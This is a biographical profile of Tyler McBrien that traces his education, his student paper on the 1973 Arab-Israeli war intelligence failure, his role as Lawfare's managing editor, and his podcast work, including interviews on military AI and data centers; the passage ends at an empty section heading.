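# Tyler McBrien: career path to managing editor of Lawfare

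## Education and work before Lawfare

Tyler McBrien is an editor, journalist and podcast host. Since 2022 he has been managing editor of Lawfare, a US online publication on national security, law and policy. Before that he worked in research, education and editing, and his published biographies list no earlier newsroom job.

Two law professors, Jack Goldsmith of Harvard and Robert Chesney of the University of Texas, founded Lawfare as a blog in 2010 with Benjamin Wittes, who wrote about legal affairs at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. Its name means the use of law as a weapon in conflict. The nonprofit Lawfare Institute publishes the site, which usually covers subjects such as surveillance, war powers and cybersecurity.

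### Claremont McKenna College

McBrien majored in international relations and history at Claremont McKenna, a liberal arts college in Southern California. The fullest account of his time there is Princeton in Africa's *Tyler McBrien*, a short profile from just before he left for a fellowship in South Africa. The profile doesn't include years, but it mentions a paper he wrote for the CIA in his junior year, and the symposium that went with the paper took place in January 2013. His junior year was therefore 2012–13, and he would have graduated in 2014 if he took the usual four years.

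McBrien spent part of his degree in Marseille and in Fez, Morocco, studying French and North African culture and history. Throughout his time at the college, he also worked at its Mgrublian Center for Human Rights. The center combines teaching with research, internships and student-led task forces, with the Holocaust as a central subject, according to Claremont McKenna College's *Welcome to The Mgrublian Center for Human Rights*. At the center, he wrote a paper on the 2011 famine in Somalia for the International Network of Genocide Scholars.

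In the summer after his sophomore year (2012, by the same calculation), he went to northern Tanzania for the Asante Africa Foundation, an education charity, and interviewed teachers and students about a new public debate programme.

A year later, in the summer after his junior year, he interned at the Council on Foreign Relations, a nonpartisan think tank, in its Center for Preventive Action, which studies how to prevent violent conflicts. He also worked for the Council as an editor in a separate job, but Princeton in Africa's profile lists only the internship.

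### The paper on the 1973 war

McBrien's paper for the CIA is the only piece of this student work available in full online, so readers can evaluate its argument.

Its subject is the famous failure of Israeli and American intelligence to foresee the attack by Egypt and Syria on Israeli forces in the Sinai peninsula and the Golan Heights on 6 October 1973. Nearly forty years later the CIA released a collection of records on the war through its Historical Collections Division, which declassifies documents on historically significant subjects and organises events around them, according to the symposium booklet, *President Nixon and the Role of Intelligence in the 1973 Arab-Israeli War* (CIA, 2013). New Hampshire Public Radio (2013) reported that the documents showed CIA analysts still assuring President Nixon and his secretary of state, Henry Kissinger, at the last minute that an attack was unlikely.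 In December 1973 an official post-mortem had already called those judgements "quite simply, obviously, and starkly" wrong.

McBrien wrote his paper, *Henry Kissinger, Bureaucratic Politics, and the 1973 War*, with Richard Ahne. The CIA's online reading room keeps it with the 1973 records under the label "Student Paper", and the file name suggests it dates from 10 December 2012. The paper's 44 endnotes cite Kissinger's memoirs, published diplomatic records and papers from the CIA's files.

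Ahne and McBrien (2012) take their framework from the political scientist Morton Halperin. In his "bureaucratic politics model", a government's policy comes out of a contest among departments, agencies and individuals, not from any single actor. These participants may all sincerely believe they are serving the national interest. Each organisation has an "essence", Halperin's term for its dominant internal view of its missions and capabilities, and tends to favour policies that make it look more important.

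This contest was over the Middle East. The State Department, under Secretary William Rogers, saw itself as the chief go-between for Egypt and Israel. It wanted a comprehensive settlement but was willing to start with interim steps, such as a limited disengagement from the Suez Canal. It was in a hurry because tensions could escalate at any time. Kissinger, then Nixon's national security adviser, preferred to wait. He expected a long stalemate to frustrate the Arab states into moderation and draw them away from the Soviet Union and towards Washington.

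Ahne and McBrien argue that Kissinger prevailed because he had the president's confidence and Rogers did not. Halperin treats a person's relationship with the president as the most important source of influence, and calls someone in Kissinger's position a "special agent", who is tied to no single department and can work across all of them. The paper's best example is a secret channel between Kissinger and Hafiz Ismail, the national security adviser to Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat. Before one meeting with Ismail, Kissinger told the Israeli ambassador, Yitzhak Rabin, that he planned "to say next to nothing". He was stalling, and the State Department did not know. Ahne and McBrien note that Kissinger later admitted how incoherent this made American policy, since the Egyptians could exploit the gap between his efforts and the State Department's.

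The last part of the argument concerns how information reached Nixon. He accepted intelligence reports only from the director of the CIA, and Kissinger or one of his senior staff screened whatever was sent to him. Ahne and McBrien see three tactics from Halperin's catalogue in this arrangement: going around formal channels, keeping people with unwelcome facts away from senior officials, and structuring reports so that those officials see what one wants them to see. They conclude that the policy of delay, and the small circle that ran it, kept American policymakers from seeing the attack coming. The paper ends by warning against concentrating too much power over foreign policy in one place.

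The account of the infighting is well supported, and much of it rests on Kissinger's own words. It is harder to show that the infighting led to the surprise. Matthew Penney, a CIA historian, argues in the CIA booklet that the agencies received reports of Egyptian and Syrian preparations, debated them and wrote about them, but still judged that there would be no attack. An intelligence document from the day the war began dismissed an attack as making little sense for Egypt and as suicidal for the Syrian president. Kissinger's control over what Nixon read cannot explain why the analysts believed this. The concentration of power in the White House is not among the six common explanations of the failure that Penney lists, which include too much trust in Israel's judgement of its own security, Sadat's history of empty threats, and the assumption that no rational leader starts a war he expects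 to lose.

Other groups of students each applied a different theory to the same question. Cohen and Davis (2012), in *Excessive Reliance on Deterrence Theory*, blame the belief that a weaker state will never attack a stronger one. Segal, Ahn and Jalota (2012), in *The Yom Kippur War*, argue that American and Israeli leaders had ruled out total war and so dismissed signs of a limited one as noise. Their paper is headed "1973 War Project", which suggests a shared assignment.

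Cohen and Davis also fill a gap in Ahne and McBrien's argument. They write that Soviet leaders warned Kissinger in May and June 1973 that war was coming, and that he did not tell the CIA, which gave great weight to intelligence about the Soviet Union. William Colby, the CIA's director, later told Kissinger that the attack would have been easier to predict if Kissinger had not cut him off from privileged information. Ahne and McBrien also cite a memorandum from Colby, but mainly to show how indispensable Kissinger had become. If Cohen and Davis are right, Kissinger's control probably did more harm by keeping information from analysts than by filtering their reports. Cohen and Davis also quote one of Kissinger's assistants, who recalled that Kissinger had read the raw reports and seen the war coming before the agencies did, though too late to matter, which fits poorly with the idea that his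 own views blinded everyone else.

It is unclear how McBrien and Ahne presented their work. According to Princeton in Africa's profile, the paper featured at the symposium, which the Nixon Presidential Library in Yorba Linda, California, hosted on 30 January 2013. The agenda printed in *President Nixon and the Role of Intelligence* lists a keynote, two featured speakers and two panels of former officials, analysts and scholars, but no student session. The students may have presented outside the printed programme, or the organisers may only have made the papers available.

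### Education research, South Africa and Chicago

McBrien's first job on record after college was researching higher education at the Education Advisory Board, which sells research and advice to universities. He then won a place with Princeton in Africa, which places graduates in fellowships with organisations across the continent and does not require them to have attended Princeton. Princeton in Africa lists him among its fellows for 2015–16. More than 180 people applied for about 50 fellowships that year, according to Holy Cross Magazine's *Casey '15 Receives Princeton in Africa Fellowship*.

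His host was Equal Education, a South African movement of students, parents, teachers and community members that campaigns for quality and equality in schooling. Social Change Initiative's *Brad Brockman*, a profile of one of the movement's former leaders, mentions campaigns for textbooks, libraries, sanitation, school transport and school building standards, and against corporal punishment, school closures and the illegal exclusion of pupils.

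The movement recruits in high schools, where its members are called "Equalizers", and some stay for years. Salzburg Global's *Nontsikelelo Dlulani* describes one who joined as a pupil in 2009, became a volunteer facilitator and later led its organising in the Western Cape, the province that includes Cape Town.

McBrien's own duties there are not on record. Princeton in Africa wrote its profile of him before he left, so it covers only his hopes for the year, which included learning some isiXhosa, one of South Africa's official languages. The fellowship fits his earlier experience, which included interviewing teachers and pupils in Tanzania and a job researching universities. Up to this point, his record has about as much to do with education as with foreign policy.

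Before joining Lawfare, McBrien also earned an MA in international relations from the University of Chicago and worked as an editor at the Council on Foreign Relations. His Lawfare staff biography, *Tyler McBrien*, lists both without dates. The profile from before he left for South Africa mentions neither, so both probably came after the fellowship. Their order is unclear. The staff biography lists the Council job before the fellowship, which is consistent with reverse chronological order, but it mentions the degree separately at the end, so he could have earned it before or after the job.

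It is also unclear what McBrien edited. His biographies describe him as an "editor with the Council on Foreign Relations", which could cover work on any of the Council's publications. The Council publishes *Foreign Affairs* and policy analysis, and its educational arm has more than 800 teaching resources for high schools and universities, according to its *About CFR Education*.

He also freelanced. *Tyler McBrien*, a contributor biography from Atmos, a magazine on climate and culture, names the Brennan Center for Justice, the Solutions Journalism Network and Tactical Tech among his clients. National Law Review's *Brennan Center for Justice at NYU School of Law* describes the center, based at New York University's law school, as part think tank, part public interest law firm and part advocacy group. Its work ranges from voting rights and campaign finance to presidential power in the fight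 against terrorism, which Lawfare also covers. The Solutions Journalism Network promotes reporting on how people respond to social problems, and Tactical Tech, a nonprofit in Berlin, works on the effects of digital technology on society. The Atmos biography gives no dates for the freelance work and does not specify whether it was writing, editing or research, but places all of it, along with the fellowship and the Council job, "prior to journalism".

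## Appointment as managing editor in 2022 and what the job involves

McBrien joined Lawfare after a year of turnover among its editors. In 2021 Susan Hennessey, the executive editor, and her colleague Margaret Taylor left for the Biden administration. That May Quinta Jurecic stepped down as managing editor, a post she had held since April 2018 according to *Jurecic CV for Brookings* (2021). She became a fellow at Brookings and stayed at Lawfare as a senior editor.

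Scott R. Anderson stood in as executive editor and Jacob Schulz took over as managing editor. Lawfare was "very short-handed" for part of this period, its editor in chief, Benjamin Wittes, wrote in *Welcoming Natalie Orpett* (2021). The post, published on 16 August, announced Orpett as the new executive editor. She had been a lawyer at Jenner & Block and Lawfare's main outside counsel for several years, and had represented a detainee before the Guantanamo military commissions. Wittes expected her to supervise a growing editorial team and develop new products with contributors.

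Less than six months later, Orpett advertised for a new managing editor. She gave no reason for the vacancy. Schulz later studied law at the University of Chicago, according to his Lawfare biography, *Jacob Schulz*. He may have left to prepare for law school, but the biography has no dates.

Lawfare posted the advertisement, *Come Work With Us* (Orpett, 2022), on 31 January 2022. In the 6 July notes to an episode of its weekly round-table podcast, *Rational Security 2.0* (Jurecic, Anderson and McBrien, 2022), McBrien is described as "Lawfare's new Managing Editor". He therefore started between those dates, but no hiring announcement or exact start date is on record. Spring or early summer is more likely than February, because recruitment takes time and he was still "new" in July.

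Jurecic, who had been managing editor until the previous year, was on the same episode. The three editors discussed testimony about Donald Trump's actions on 6 January 2021, the Saudi crown prince's possible immunity from lawsuits over the murder of the journalist Jamal Khashoggi, and a Supreme Court case about state legislatures' power over federal elections. Lawfare's managing editor has to handle articles on all of these subjects.

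### From submission to publication

Orpett's advertisement is the most detailed public description of the job. Most of it concerns articles that people outside the staff send in.

The managing editor monitors and answers all submissions and inquiries, then reads each submission to see whether Lawfare might publish it. When a piece needs specialist judgement, the managing editor consults expert reviewers or Lawfare's senior editors. Orpett did not say who makes the final decision on a difficult case.

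Once Lawfare accepts an article, the managing editor prepares it for publication and assigns an associate editor or an intern to edit it. The managing editor then oversees the final copyediting and posting to the website. The managing editor also edits some articles personally, including urgent or high-profile ones.

Lawfare's *Editorial Guidelines*, as of July 2026, require every article to have legal or policy analysis at its core. Most articles run between 1,500 and 3,000 words, and Lawfare almost never publishes opinion pieces. It wants a journalistic opening, links instead of footnotes, and as little legal Latin as possible. Many contributors are law professors or practising lawyers who are used to writing in the opposite style, so editing for Lawfare probably involves a lot of rewriting into ordinary English.

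Under the guidelines, Lawfare also rejects articles that generative AI has "primarily authored", but authors may use AI for research and for help with drafting without disclosing it. An author who cites AI output as a source, such as an analysis of a very large set of documents, must disclose that AI produced it, describe the method and justify the choice. The guidelines set no threshold for "primarily", and because disclosure of AI drafting is optional, editors may have little evidence when they suspect that a submission breaks the rule.

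### The rest of the job

The managing editor also keeps the publication schedule and commissions articles. Orpett wanted someone who would approach contributors in response to current events and to "perceived gaps in Lawfare's coverage". Commissioning gives the managing editor some influence over what Lawfare covers.

Managing people is another large part of the job. The managing editor runs the team of associate editors and interns with the executive editor, and also coordinates with the book review editors and the contributing editors, a network of outside experts attached to the site. The managing editor looks after the website with the digital media director by choosing which articles to feature, posting documents and livestreams, and checking quality.

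The advertisement briefly mentions podcasts and live events, which the managing editor would contribute to where needed or where he or she had particular expertise. Writing for the site was optional. The last duties listed were helping with fundraising and donor paperwork, and whatever else Lawfare's management assigned. McBrien's podcasts and articles are the most visible part of his work, but going by this description they could be a small share of it, since most of a managing editor's work carries no byline.

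This describes the job as Lawfare offered it in 2022. McBrien's duties may have changed since, and his place of work probably has. Orpett based the job in Washington, mainly at an office near Dupont Circle, and allowed remote work only during the pandemic, but McBrien's Atmos biography places him in New York. Lawfare has also relaxed its arrangements for at least some other staff. *Intern with Lawfare!* (Hill, 2026), a notice from October 2026, describes a hybrid internship with the option of working together in Washington.

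The staff around him has also changed. Lawfare's 2026 staff list includes an audience engagement director, Jen Patja, and a development manager, Nick Anthony, but no digital media director. Development usually means fundraising, so McBrien may work with donors less than the advertisement implied.

### How his record fits the requirements

Lawfare has not published its reasons for choosing McBrien, so any comparison between the advertisement and his record is an inference.

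The job formally required only a college degree, at least a year of relevant editorial experience, skill in managing others, and work experience in national security, law or foreign policy. Orpett added that the strongest candidates would have at least two years of related experience.

McBrien's work as an editor at the Council on Foreign Relations is the clearest match because it involved both editing and foreign policy. His biographies don't list how long he worked there, so it is unclear whether he had the two years that Orpett preferred. His master's degree in international relations exceeded the educational requirement.

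The evidence is weakest for management experience, since none of his biographies mentions supervising anyone before 2022. But the biographies are only a few lines long, and he could easily have shown such experience in a cover letter or through his references.

He has no law degree on record, though two law professors helped to found the publication. Orpett described familiarity with legal research as "helpful but not required", and his predecessors also did the job without a law degree. Jurecic lists only a bachelor's degree in government, and Schulz went to law school after he had been managing editor. This is workable because the managing editor can send a difficult legal argument to an expert for review.

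Unlike Jurecic, McBrien seems to have come to the post from outside Lawfare, as his biographies mention no earlier work for it. Jurecic had joined as an associate editor in 2016, a year after graduating, and returned as deputy managing editor in January 2018 after a few months at the Washington Post. She became managing editor that April. Schulz also had earlier ties to Lawfare, having co-written an article for it with Jurecic in 2020. McBrien has stayed longer than Jurecic, who was managing editor for about three years. By December 2026, he had held the post for at least four years and four months.

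### The crossword

Lawfare introduced a national security crossword during his first year in the job. McBrien (2022) presented it as a first for the site in *Introducing the Lawfare Crossword Puzzle (and Contest)* on 1 December 2022. Brad Wiegmann wrote the puzzle, and McBrien posted it and explained the contest. Readers who found a hidden bonus answer could enter a draw for Lawfare merchandise.

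The joke is clear from the solution, which he posted eight days later in *Lawfare Crossword Puzzle Answer* (McBrien, 2022). The bonus was a simple cipher made of eight four-letter words with "is" in the middle. Each word gives a letter substitution. For example, "rise" reads as "R is E", "disc" as "D is C", and "miss" as "M is S". Applying the substitutions to the letters RDMLPLSD, in order, produces "ecstatic". Twenty-two people sent in an answer.

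McBrien doesn't say in his posts whether the crossword was his idea or Wiegmann's. Wiegmann wrote another, *Inside Job*, for February 2026, again with a bonus answer and a prize draw (Hickey, 2026). By then Anna Hickey, the associate editor for communications, was posting the crossword.

### His place at Lawfare in 2026

McBrien still holds the post. The notes to the 3 December 2026 episode of the podcast *Rational Security* (Tabatabai, 2026) list him as Lawfare's managing editor and Wittes as its editor in chief. Orpett was still executive editor on 1 October, according to *Lawfare Daily* (Patja, 2026). McBrien therefore still works under the same two people who ran Lawfare's editorial side when he applied.

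Lawfare's *Masthead*, as of July 2026, lists him third, directly below them. Two associate editors, Katherine Pompilio and Peter Beck, come next, followed by Hickey and one editorial intern, Sarah Willrich. The team is small for a site that publishes articles this long, and it relies on a much larger group of part-time and outside editors. The masthead lists ten senior editors, two foreign policy editors, a book review editor and more than sixty contributing editors, most of whom have other jobs at universities, law firms or think tanks. It also lists several fellows and eleven student contributors.

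McBrien's title covers every subject, and other people at Lawfare specialise in AI. Kevin Frazier, a senior editor, is the AI Innovation and Law Fellow at the University of Texas School of Law. Jakub Kraus holds Lawfare's Tarbell Fellowship, which supports journalists who cover AI. Peter Salib, a contributing editor, teaches law at the University of Houston and co-directs the Center for Law and AI Risk. If Lawfare still reviews submissions as it did in 2022, McBrien can ask colleagues like these to assess an article on AI.

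Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, appears on the masthead as both research director and a senior editor. According to a Lawfare biography, he is on leave from the university and is a member of technical staff at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The July masthead mentions his university post but not Anthropic, so the move is probably more recent, and it is unclear whether he has kept his roles at Lawfare.

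Lawfare has been adding staff in this area. By August 2026 it was advertising for a full-time assistant for its AI Research Program and two data journalism fellows.

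## Podcast hosting since 2022, including episodes on AI

Podcasts were a minor item in the 2022 job advertisement, but McBrien appeared on them while still new in the job. He started as a guest on Rational Security, then interviewed people for The Lawfare Podcast, and in 2025 co-hosted the narrative series Escalation.

### Rational Security

McBrien's earliest appearance on record on this weekly round table is the July 2022 episode that introduced him as managing editor.

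He later returned for an episode called "Zero Out of Ten" with Scott R. Anderson, Benjamin Wittes and a researcher from the Chicago Council on Global Affairs, a think tank. The episode is undated but appears among the newer ones on the page for Lawfare's *The Coming Wave*.

On 20 May 2026, McBrien, Wittes and Roger Parloff, a senior editor, spent an hour answering questions from Lawfare's paying supporters, according to the episode list for Lawfare's *The Hi Robot Edition*. Topics included immigration policy and the lawsuits over the administration's mandatory detention policy.

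### Interviews on The Lawfare Podcast

The Lawfare Podcast is the main interview programme. Lawfare now publishes its episodes under the name Lawfare Daily, though McBrien was still opening with "It's the Lawfare Podcast" in August 2026.

Some of his 2022 episodes covered court cases. One was a panel on the special master in the Mar-a-Lago case, the outside reviewer a judge appointed to go through the documents the FBI had seized from Donald Trump's Florida home. In others, Parloff gave updates on the trial of members of the Oath Keepers, a far-right militia, over the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021. That year McBrien also interviewed the political scientist Neta Crawford about the Pentagon and climate change, a topic much further from Lawfare's usual legal subjects.

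His interviews from 2025 and 2026 cover at least as wide a range of subjects. He spoke to the historian Joey Kellner about the Soviet collapse and to John Dinkelman about the US Foreign Service, the corps of career diplomats. In a newer episode, he interviewed Jasper Craven, whom Lawfare describes as a freelance reporter on the military and veterans, about Craven's book on military education and American manhood. The interviews in this selection cover history and social questions about as often as law, which fits his background in international relations.

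### Escalation

Escalation is a narrative history of relations between the United States and Ukraine that Lawfare made with Goat Rodeo, an audio production company in Washington. McBrien co-hosted it with Anastasiia Lapatina, Lawfare's Ukraine Fellow and a former national reporter at the Kyiv Independent. Max Johnston of Goat Rodeo shares the credit with them on the first episode. Lawfare says the series drew on more than 50 interviews with diplomats, journalists, spies and decision-makers.

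The first episode came out on 24 February 2025, the third anniversary of Russia's full-scale invasion. That day McBrien, Lapatina and Wittes discussed the series before an audience at the Brookings Institution with two of its senior fellows, Fiona Hill and Constanze Stelzenmüller. Lawfare released the recording as a podcast, *Trump's Return and the Fate of Ukraine*, which contains McBrien's fullest account of how the series began.

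He told the audience that the invasion had surprised him, as he would expect, since he was no expert on Russia or Ukraine. But he sensed that people who watched the region closely were surprised too, and he and his colleagues wanted to find out why. He also thought that misinformation and revisionism had distorted the history, and he hoped to correct it. Lapatina had already been a guest on *Live from Ukraine*, which Wittes hosted, and that is probably how she came to the project.

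The work took about a year, and McBrien and Lapatina often talked over Zoom. McBrien said that whenever he felt tired of an edit, it was humbling to have a colleague on the call who was eight years younger, had a baby and was sitting in an air-raid shelter.

The opening episode, *Chicken Kyiv* (McBrien, Lapatina and Johnston, 2025), is about American fears in 1991 that an independent Ukraine would make the world more dangerous. Its title is the mocking name a columnist gave to a speech President George H. W. Bush made in Kyiv. Wittes described the speech as "not quite against Ukrainian independence, but almost against", and Lapatina interrupted to say that it was against independence. Wittes saw the speech as the start of a cycle in which Ukrainians expect American backing and get less than they thought the United States had promised.

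The second turn was the Budapest Memorandum of 1994, which McBrien explained at the event. When the Soviet Union broke up, a large part of its nuclear arsenal was in Ukraine. The Ukrainians could not really operate the weapons, because much of the command system was in Moscow. Maintaining them was also very expensive, but having them gave Ukraine some security. Ukraine agreed to give them up in return for financial incentives and a promise about its safety. The Americans understood the promise as an "assurance", the Ukrainians understood it as closer to a guarantee, and the two translations differed. In McBrien's view, the United States wanted the ambiguity because it left room to manoeuvre, and Russia later took advantage of it.

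He and Lapatina disagreed about whether the deal was right. He thought it was very important for Ukraine to give up the weapons, and she did not. He said their arguments over the episodes became a small version of the relationship they were describing. The disagreement probably helped the series, because it was about two countries misunderstanding each other and had a host from each who could argue the point.

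Wittes said that McBrien played the "naive American" in the series, who keeps discovering things he had never heard of. McBrien replied that it came naturally, but Wittes called it a persona and said McBrien was far from naive. The role gives the other speakers a reason to explain what most American listeners don't know. At Brookings, McBrien did some of the explaining himself, telling any "naive Americans" in the audience that "Chicken Kyiv" is not only a dish but also an insult.

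The series launched days after the Trump administration had turned sharply against Ukraine, and McBrien called the previous three weeks "a bit of a proof of concept" for it. He doubted that the shift was the complete reversal in American policy that The New York Times had just condemned. He cited Borys Tarasyuk, a Ukrainian diplomat interviewed for the series, who said that the United States had always looked at Ukraine through Russian glasses. McBrien thought the administration had picked the worst lessons from this history and was accelerating them.

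The last regular episode, *Boiling The Frog* (Lapatina, Tymoshenko and McBrien, 2025), came out on 14 April 2025. In it, Lapatina and Yulia Tymoshenko, a journalist who shares her name with a former Ukrainian prime minister, recount the 2022 invasion, the American effort to arm Ukraine and the tensions that followed. McBrien is credited on the episode, but the two Ukrainians tell the story.

Lawfare calls this the seventh and final episode, but its podcast feed description lists eight. A bonus interview with John Mearsheimer may account for the difference. Mearsheimer, a political scientist at the University of Chicago, where McBrien earned his master's degree, blames the war mainly on NATO's expansion. McBrien, Lapatina and Wittes also spoke about making the series at Harvard's Davis Center for Russian and Eurasian Studies.

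### Episodes on AI

McBrien has hosted at least four interviews that deal with AI, not counting one on immigration enforcement. Most are about weapons and the companies that sell them.

McBrien recalls that the earliest episode was in 2022, with the journalist Jonathan Guyer. Guyer had written for the news site Vox about Rebellion Defense, a start-up selling software to the military. As McBrien later summarised it, Guyer argued that the company often labelled products "AI" without having the technology to justify the label.

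The next was *Governing the Use of Autonomous Weapons and AI in Warfare* (McBrien, Kahn and Patja, 2024), published on 1 March 2024. The guest was Lauren Kahn, a senior research analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology who, like McBrien, had worked at the Council on Foreign Relations. The war in Gaza prompted the episode. Israeli forces had struck more than 22,000 targets there by mid-December 2023, and the Israeli military said it had used an AI targeting system called "The Gospel" to select many of them. The high number of civilian deaths had alarmed many people.

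McBrien and Kahn discussed whether autonomous weapons can have ethical uses, along with a few nightmare scenarios. Kahn opposed an outright ban. She preferred incremental steps, including confidence-building measures such as information sharing, which make armed forces less likely to misread each other. She was hopeful that militaries could use AI responsibly. McBrien's own view of a ban is not on record.

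#### Data centers in Pennsylvania

McBrien interviewed Maia Woluchem, Livia Garofalo and Joan Mukogosi in *A Trip Through Pennsylvania's Nascent AI Data Center Industry* (McBrien, Woluchem and colleagues, 2025), an episode from 18 September. The three had been travelling across the state for Data & Society, a research institute that studies the social effects of technology. They wanted to know what changes when AI companies build in places with a long history of industry and industrial decline.

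McBrien asked his guests why they had chosen Pennsylvania. He suggested that the state, having built the country's infrastructure in the past, now has the chance to do so again, but admitted he was making it sound too rosy and asked how this compared with what they had seen. Woluchem answered that most of the promised jobs are in construction and end when the building is finished. Many of the rest are contract jobs and may not go to local people. Woluchem contrasted them with the old steel jobs, which had strong unions and paid enough to buy a house, and added that even the robber barons lived in town and built the library. McBrien remarked that things must be bad if people were growing nostalgic for robber barons.

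He then brought up someone in eastern Pennsylvania who had told the researchers that a data center was not ideal, but that it would bring some jobs and was better than an immigration detention center. McBrien asked whether that was a real choice or a "false binary" created by the Trump administration's industrial policy. Mukogosi confirmed that residents talked about the choice in those terms and that a data center seemed better to them than a prison, but she did not really settle whether the choice was a false one.

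The group had also visited Three Mile Island, the site of a nuclear accident in 1979. Constellation Energy is restarting the reactor that wasn't involved in the accident, under a deal to power Microsoft's data centers. McBrien quoted a local campaigner, Eric Epstein, who had told the researchers that the United States was fighting "an AI war against China" in Pennsylvania, and asked whether this appeal to patriotism motivated people. Mukogosi didn't think it did. She had heard it from politicians and investors at an energy summit in Pittsburgh, while residents talked about jobs and local investment.

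McBrien argued that the stories of renewal and of a race with China both support the push for deregulation, and he asked what deregulation would mean in practice for permits, labour and the environment. This was his most searching question, but Woluchem gave little detail in her answer. She said the administration's AI Action Plan would make it very hard for states and towns to regulate land use and environmental effects, but she could not recall its wording.

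So he asked a simpler question, whether any community had won even something small. She said some had, particularly in the South, though again she couldn't remember a specific example. She then described methods under discussion in Pennsylvania, such as capping the size of buildings in industrial zones so that the largest data centers would not fit. One obstacle is secrecy, since residents may not learn of a deal until minutes before the public hearing.

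McBrien's impression was that people talk less about AI's physical infrastructure than about its software. He also guessed that some of the most powerful people making decisions about AI don't quite understand it.

McBrien was easier on his guests than on the politicians and companies they criticised. When Garofalo repeated the popular claim that ten ChatGPT queries use half a litre of water, McBrien did not ask where the figure came from. All three guests had worked on the same project, and nobody from a developer or the state government was there to defend the data centers. The only case for them came from McBrien, who briefly told the hopeful story and disowned it as he did so.

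#### Silicon Valley and the Pentagon

He returned to military technology on 5 August 2026 with *The Rise of the Military-Technology Complex with Bernice Yeung* (McBrien, Yeung and Patja, 2026). Yeung is managing editor of the investigative reporting programme at the University of California, Berkeley's journalism school. She had written a long article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* on how Silicon Valley and the Pentagon drifted apart and came back together.

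The usual version of this history starts with a 1993 dinner, the "Last Supper", at which a Pentagon official told defence contractors that spending was about to fall sharply and that they had to merge or go out of business. McBrien introduced the story, which Silicon Valley now tells about itself, as partly "self-mythology". Yeung agreed that it was too simple, and said a longer history of privatisation also helped reduce dozens of contractors to five large ones.

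Yeung then described how the defence secretary, Ash Carter, went to Stanford University in 2015 to announce a new unit that would help technology companies do business with the Pentagon faster. McBrien asked, "And did that work?" and pointed out that relations between Washington and the technology companies had stayed bad for years afterwards. Yeung answered that money made the difference, since the Pentagon has a budget of nearly a trillion dollars.

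McBrien then recalled his interview with Guyer about Rebellion Defense. He said that money on that scale gives people a motive to exaggerate, and he compared the case to that of Elizabeth Holmes, whose blood-testing company Theranos collapsed in a fraud scandal. He asked Yeung how she had dealt with founders who profit from making their technology sound good.

She also said that early in her reporting she had tried to add up what the Pentagon spends on unclassified AI projects, which she now considered a fool's errand. Contracts describe AI in many ways, some AI projects never use the term, and it isn't always clear what companies with "AI" in their names do for the government. She ended up focusing on companies whose contracts were explicitly for warfare. She said the vagueness makes it hard to know whether taxpayers are getting a good deal or whether the military is using the technology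 responsibly.

McBrien then asked about innovation and safety. He said that many Silicon Valley leaders would abandon safety limits if it were up to them, and credited people in the military with being more cautious. Yeung was less sure that this caution would last. Former defence officials had told her that they expected careful testing, because soldiers' lives depend on the weapons too, but technology companies were spending more and more on lobbying and campaign donations. She wondered who would push back, and mentioned AI workers as one possibility. Google employees had protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon AI programme, and some OpenAI employees had recently given large sums to a political group that wants more regulation.

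### His share of Lawfare's AI coverage

At least five episodes of Lawfare Daily dealt with AI between July and September 2026, each with a different host. Anderson hosted *Nuclear Weapons in the Age of AI, with Joshua Keating* (Anderson, Keating and Patja, 2026) on 8 July. A week later, senior editor Kate Klonick covered AI targeting, the subject of McBrien's 2024 interview, in *AI Targeting Systems Are Coming* (Klonick, Feldstein and Patja, 2026).

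After McBrien's episode with Yeung in August, foreign policy editor Daniel Byman hosted *How Terrorist Groups are Using Artificial Intelligence* (Juelich, 2026) on 1 September. Kevin Frazier, the senior editor who specialises in AI, hosted *The Policy Implications of the AI Vibe Shift* (Purser, 2026) on 29 September. The year before, Alan Rozenshtein interviewed law professor Ashley Deeks about her book on AI and secrecy in national security for *The Double Black Box* (Rozenshtein, Deeks and Patja, 2025).

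Lawfare also has a podcast devoted to AI, Scaling Laws, whose co-hosts include Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly. Lawfare doesn't publish a count of AI episodes by host, but McBrien's known ones average about one a year, so he must have hosted far fewer than Scaling Laws has released. His approach also has little in common with that podcast's. McBrien came to AI through a war, a set of road trips and two pieces of investigative journalism, while Frazier's September episode, with Bores among the guests, was about AI policy itself, including President Trump's plans for an "AI Force" and an AI czar.

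## Investigations and writing for other publications

McBrien has continued to freelance while working at Lawfare. His biographies list work in The New York Times, The Washington Post, The Atlantic, Slate, Foreign Policy, The New Republic, Mother Jones, the Los Angeles Review of Books, The Dial, The Baffler and The Intercept. His Atmos biography also lists appearances on MSNBC, the BBC and the Australian and Canadian public broadcasters.

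In August 2025 he wrote an essay for The Baffler, a left-wing magazine, on how American police came to use hollow-point bullets. These bullets expand inside the body and cause wider wounds, and an 1899 international declaration banned their use in wars between its signatories. In a Bluesky post about the essay, McBrien said the history shows that police militarisation works like a "reverse ratchet", since restraints are easy to remove and much harder to restore. Police departments usually defend hollow-points as less likely to pass through a suspect and hit a bystander, so militarisation may not be the whole explanation.

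His Intercept biography lists him as a 2024–25 fellow of the Law & Justice Journalism Project, which supports journalists who cover the justice system. The biography doesn't mention what he worked on as a fellow, but it may have been the Baffler essay, given the essay's subject and timing.

At least three of his later articles grew out of a single investigation, Deportation, Inc.

### Deportation, Inc.

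Deportation, Inc. is a series of short videos by Lawfare and SITU Research about the companies that profit from US immigration enforcement. SITU is a Brooklyn group of architects, computer scientists and researchers who reconstruct contested events from visual and other evidence. Its clients have included the International Criminal Court and the Associated Press. The first two videos, an introduction and a chapter on detention, came out on 10 December 2025.

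The idea seems to have come from SITU. Gauri Bahuguna, its deputy director of research, described the project's origins in *'Deportation, Inc.' and the Rise of the Immigration Enforcement Economy* (McBrien, Bahuguna and colleagues, 2025), a Lawfare Daily episode that McBrien hosted on 19 December. The project began in 2023 as a study of how the border extends into the rest of the country, and shifted to the business of enforcement during the 2024 election campaign.

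Jon Nealon, a documentary filmmaker, produced and edited the first videos and wrote their music. The credits in SITU's launch announcement (2025) also list Bahuguna, Ali Hafez, Brad Samuels and Evan Grothjan from SITU, and Laura Genes as narrator. McBrien is the only person listed from Lawfare.

The Architectural League's *Deportation Inc* (2026), a notice for a New York screening, calls McBrien the project's "editorial publishing partner" but doesn't define the term. According to SITU's announcement, Lawfare contributed legal analysis and a national security focus, while SITU did the mapping and modelling. McBrien therefore probably worked more on the argument and its publication than on the data. He has also hosted podcast episodes, moderated public events and written articles to accompany the videos.

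### The argument about profit

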